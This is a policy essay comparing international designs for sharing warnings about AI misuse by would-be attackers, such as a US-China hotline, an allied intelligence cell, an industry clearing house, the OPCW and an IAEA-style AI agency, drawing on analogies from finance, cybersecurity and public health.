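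The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. The United States and China are both members. Banks and investors are wary of listed countries, so governments hurry to change their laws. According to the FATF's own 2022 review, 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36% in 2012, but results in practice were much weaker. A similar body could assess countries' rules on DNA screening. It would have less leverage, because few countries depend on selling DNA the way they depend on foreign banks, and attackers could use a public list of weak countries to choose where to buy.

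Computer emergency response teams share technical signs of attacks more than information about people. The first started at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a worm disabled much of the early internet, and an international forum called FIRST now links more than 700 such teams. Members mark their messages with colours that show how far the receiver may pass them on. In 2009 security companies and internet registries, including China's, worked together to block the web addresses that the makers of Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of computers, needed to control it. They couldn't clean other people's machines, and millions stayed infected. An AI clearing house would also have limited powers, since it could get an account closed but couldn't search the user's home.

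Politics has disrupted cooperation even among these technicians. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and it suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022.

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) recommends that governments check whether existing cybersecurity arrangements can be adapted before creating new ones, and that they set up platforms for reporting AI misuse. This is good advice for jailbreaks, which resemble software flaws. It is less useful against someone plotting an attack, because fixing a flaw doesn't remove knowledge that person already has, such as how to grow a virus.

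Disease reporting has the strictest deadlines. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries must assess a worrying outbreak within 48 hours and, if it could become an international emergency, notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. Each country keeps a contact point on duty at all hours. The WHO can also ask a government to verify unofficial reports. It may keep the source confidential when justified, which eases the disclosure dilemma.

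Researchers led by Emily Chan found that the median time between the start of an outbreak and its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2009. The current International Health Regulations took effect only in 2007, so better internet access probably explains much of the improvement. The reporting system has also failed badly. The WHO learned of the first Covid cases in Wuhan from public sources, before China formally notified it. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in 2021, other governments banned flights from the region within days. A government might likewise fear export bans and lawsuits if it admitted that its leading company's AI model had helped a plotter, so any channel for reporting AI misuse needs a promise not to punish whoever reports.

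Qi Haotian, in his reply to Chan, considers these health networks a useful parallel because they connect governments with laboratories and private organisations. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that a Cold War hotline is the wrong template because only a few states hold nuclear weapons, while AI spreads everywhere. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang is right about the spread, but an outbreak becomes visible when people fall ill, and a plotter tries to go unnoticed until then.

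### A hotline between two powers

The most detailed hotline design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They propose a voluntary line between civilian agencies. In one option, the State Department would run the American end with technical help from CAISI, the American AI institute, while China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Officials would exchange technical facts about incidents, and the receiving government would decide what to do. They would also practise using the line in quiet periods. Karson and Koh call this one of the cheapest tools available, which is plausible because it mainly needs a few trained people at each end.

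The proposed scope includes misuse by non-state actors, but the definition of an incident would miss most plots because it requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Stopping one person with an incubator takes only a small police response. The line would also exclude intelligence exchange and any finding about who was responsible. These exclusions make the line easier to accept, but a warning about a plotter is of little use if the sender can't indicate who he might be.

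Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add regular meetings to the line, where officials define incidents, share information and review each case afterwards. They model this on the two countries' talks about safety at sea. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University prefers a military hotline, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. That suits his concern about automated cyberattacks that escalate too fast for people to intervene. But soldiers are the wrong people to call about a suspicious DNA order, and Karson and Koh warn that military channels are especially likely to break down in a political dispute.

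Such lines have a poor record. American calls to Beijing went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A call on the defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* concludes that Beijing rarely uses such links in a crisis, whereas Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times during the Cold War. But those failures occurred when the two governments were in dispute with each other, and Beijing would have more reason to answer a call about a terrorist in Shenzhen.

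The channel the two presidents agreed on in September is more limited than either proposal. Yang describes it as an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff.

### A joint team of allies

The American centre that Hersman proposes for sharing threat intelligence would include allies only as partners. A joint cell would go further and put analysts from several allied countries in one secure office. They could see classified reports, test results and names, then send a version without the sources to the police of whichever participating country could act.

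The cell could compare a company's alarm with an intelligence report, so it would be the hardest of the five to fool with a planted story. It would also be fairly expensive, because members would need cleared staff and secure computers. They might also have to change their export control laws. The British AI institute has cost about £66 million a year, so tens of millions of pounds a year is a reasonable guess for the cell.

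Disputes between allies can also disrupt cooperation. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. In June 2026 it cut off everyone, including allies, from Anthropic's strongest models. A cell that depended on American companies and intelligence might not survive a dispute with the United States, even if it could survive one with China.

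The larger problem with an allied cell is that some countries and developers would stay outside it. A Chinese developer would have no reason to report to a body run by foreign intelligence services, and many developing countries would see it as another rich countries' club. Hatz cites the same criticism of proposals for leading states to control AI chips together. One of these, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", tries to address it by promising other countries a broad share of AI's benefits. An allied cell could similarly offer warnings to non-members and would lose little by doing so.

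### A clearing house outside government

The Frontier Model Forum already lets its member companies share information about jailbreaks and other threats. A fuller clearing house would also admit DNA suppliers, equipment dealers and developers from other countries. A non-profit might run it so that no competitor controlled the data. The Korea Times opinion piece *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) calls for direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers can share safety information, and for industry groups in both countries to learn from real attempts at misuse.

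Child protection offers a working model on a much larger scale. American law requires online services that find child sexual abuse material to report it to a non-profit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards the reports to police around the world. The center received more than 36 million reports in 2023, over 90% of them about users outside the United States. A private body can therefore routinely pass an American company's warning to foreign police, if the law provides for it. But investigators complain that many of the reports contain too little information to act on. And a question about viruses, unlike an illegal image, usually isn't proof of a crime.

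The clearing house would be cheap, perhaps a few million dollars a year, because companies already have the records and much of the software exists. It could send warning signs of misuse to every member within minutes and use encrypted matching to find customers who appear on two lists. Governments would be reluctant to give it secrets. China poses a particular difficulty because it has required companies since 2021 to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. If it applied a similar rule to AI models, a jailbreak for an American model shared with a developer in Beijing could reach the Chinese state before anyone had fixed the flaw.

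### A new task for an old body

Nobody appears to have published a full plan for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) or the Security Council's 1540 Committee to handle warnings about AI misuse. Zheng Lefeng comes closest in another essay replying to Chan. Zheng asks the United States and China to put non-state actors on the agenda of the UN's new AI bodies and to link that work to UN counterterrorism.

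The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an attractive option because almost every country already belongs to it, and states could add a small reporting desk without negotiating a treaty. They could send the desk notices of attempted misuse, with names removed, and its staff could circulate them to all members. The OPCW has about 500 employees, laboratories and rules for handling confidential data. It is also a target for spies. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into its network from a car parked nearby.

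The 1540 Committee has only a handful of experts. It consists of the Security Council's 15 members, so Russia and China would see whatever the United States sent, and vice versa. All members must agree on its decisions. Disagreement can also end such a body's work. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a similar body, the group of UN experts who monitored sanctions against North Korea, and their work ended the following month. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. It could continue the reporting, but without the UN's authority.

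Either organisation could do something useful with patterns and statistics. Neither should be the place where police wait for a name.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI called in 2023 for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Hatz finds that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic AI risk. Belfield offers one of the fuller plans, for an International AI Agency that would grow out of the allied network of AI institutes. The institutes would start by testing models together and agreeing on safeguards at AI summits. Later the agency would monitor whether countries complied, and finally it would inspect data centres. It would also promote research and share AI's benefits.

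Countries would have an incentive to join the agency because, under a companion agreement, only those that followed its rules could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield argues that the AI chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

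Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* is more doubtful. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. The line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is also fairly clear, while the same AI model can speed up research and help someone kill. Both arguments are sound because they concern different things. Inspectors could find a large data centre, but they couldn't tell from its chips whether a customer was asking about a vaccine or a weapon.

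The agency would therefore receive test results and evidence about countries' rules, but very little about people. If a country broke the rules, the others could withhold chips. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and now spends over €400 million a year. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades. An AI agency might eventually gain the IAEA's skill in protecting and checking intelligence, but the IAEA developed that skill only after more than 30 years and a failure in Iraq.

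### How the five compare

| Design | Speed | Protection of sources | Reach | Resistance to false reports | Survival of a political crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China hotline | Hours, if someone answers | Fair, since the sender chooses the words | Most leading AI companies, but only two countries | Weak, since the receiver must check alone | Weak |
| Allied team | Hours to days | Good | American AI companies and allied police, but nothing Chinese | Good, since analysts can compare records | Good against rivals, weaker if Washington falls out with allies |
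| Clearing house | Minutes for technical signs, days for a customer | Good for company secrets, poor for state secrets | Potentially wide, but voluntary | Fair, if two companies' records must match | Fair, though export controls may force members out |
| OPCW or 1540 Committee | Weeks to months | Fair at the OPCW, poor in the committee | Nearly all states, few companies | Fair at the OPCW, poor in the committee | Fair at the OPCW, poor in the committee |
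| New AI agency | Years to set up, then probably weeks | Potentially good | Wide, if access to chips persuades states to join | Potentially good | Uncertain |

These ratings are judgements, and the last row is largely guesswork. The allied team does best on most tests, but its reach has a serious gap. A clearing house would fill part of that gap at low cost, particularly if Chinese DNA suppliers joined. Nearly all the options are vulnerable to planted reports. Governments have misused Interpol, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, by issuing wanted-person notices to pursue dissidents abroad. Interpol now reviews notices before publishing them, but a hotline has no intermediary to make such checks.

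### The four-country plot again

The man lives in country A, uses an AI model from B, and buys DNA in C and equipment in D. Suppose the hotline connects only A and B. The AI company reports him to an official in B, though the law may not require it to, and the official sends his account details to A. If police in A can identify him, they can find the parcels from C and D in their own customs records, so C and D don't need to be connected to the hotline. If A weren't connected, the hotline would be useless because B couldn't use it to send the details to the country where he lives.

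Suppose A, B and C all belong to an allied team. Its analysts check the company's report against suspicious DNA orders and find the same e-mail address on an order in C. Police in A now have two signals and an old complaint about a threat, which is enough for a visit and perhaps a warrant. If C were not a member, the team would lack the matching order, and the man would be one of thousands who ask odd questions. If A were not a member, the team might know almost everything about him but would still have to persuade a government it doesn't trust to send police to his home.

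Through a clearing house, the company and the DNA supplier could find the match themselves, whichever countries they were in. This might be the fastest way to identify a suspect. But the man can avoid a match by using a second e-mail address, and someone would still have to report a correct match to the police. If the clearing house kept to the Frontier Model Forum's current list of permitted uses, it might have to ask the company before telling the police.

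The other designs would help little in this case. The 1540 Committee would only have B's and C's laws on file, and the new agency's inspectors would visit the data centre in B and find nothing wrong.

### Two powers, allies or everyone

Supporters of starting with the United States and China point out that the two countries have most of the leading models. Karson and Koh add that fewer parties means fewer competing agendas. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a more modest start, with talks to build a common understanding of biological, chemical and cyber misuse before negotiating an outcome. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a small but real chance of an early agreement on DNA screening or model safeguards. On the Chinese side, CISS suggests organising the dialogue around shared risks,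 including misuse by non-state actors.

Hersman would start with allies because they already trust each other with secrets. Belfield's agency would also start with allies and expand later. Outsiders might then refuse to join a system whose rules they had no part in writing. Zheng and Yang stress how widely AI spreads, which is a reason to include all states early. But Rice and Lindsey Curtet acknowledge that global governance is slow and costly, and the biological weapons talks are an example of this.

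By a rough calculation, an institution with wider membership could help stop many more plots. Suppose that stopping a plot takes the AI company's record, the police where the plotter lives, and a record from at least one of two suppliers. If the company, the plotter and each supplier independently have a 40% chance of being in the United States or China, a channel between the two countries has everything it needs in about 10% of plots (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.64). For a group of allies that raises each chance to 60%, the figure is about 30%, and for a worldwide body that raises it to 95%, about 90%.

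These numbers are invented and calculated as if the locations were unrelated. If the AI company were always in one of the two powers, their channel would reach about 26% of plots. Membership also doesn't guarantee sharing. If governments gave the worldwide body what it needed in only one case out of ten, it would stop 9% of plots, fewer than allies would stop if they always shared.

The dispute over order is partly unnecessary, because different kinds of information can be shared within different groups first, and one kind should not have to wait for another. Allies can exchange names and intelligence now. Washington and Beijing can agree on a short warning message and send it through the police contacts they already use in drug cases. According to Global Times, Xi said in November that this kind of cooperation could go deeper. Descriptions of suspicious behaviour and standards for DNA screening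 can go to everyone, since they become more useful with each company that uses them.

### Should the same body limit AI development?

Some proposals go well beyond misuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a council led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow.

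The treaty would make intelligence gathering part of its enforcement. Spy agencies and police would find existing AI chips through supply records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The United States and China could each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other or a central agency.

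Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce misuse, so people who don't fear extinction might still support it. They are partly right. No warning system can monitor private copies of open-weight models, and Özcan and colleagues find no common standard for deciding when a developer may release such a model. A limit on training would at least slow the arrival of more dangerous models.

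The draft would do little about the models people already have. It deliberately keeps current AI applications available, and someone plotting an attack on one home computer would be far below its limit of 16 chips. Chip inspectors and police investigators also need different skills and look at different evidence. Putting both in a single body could save some money on secure offices and confidentiality rules, but not much else.

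Combining the tasks would also endanger the easier one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, that the treaty would give up the American lead and that verification could leak sensitive information. Kyle Chan considers any AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A government that would gladly pass on a terrorist's name may refuse if the office receiving it can also demand entry to its data centres. If states later agree to limit AI development, they can create a separate inspectorate and let it send anything it learns about a weapons plot to the people who already handle warnings.
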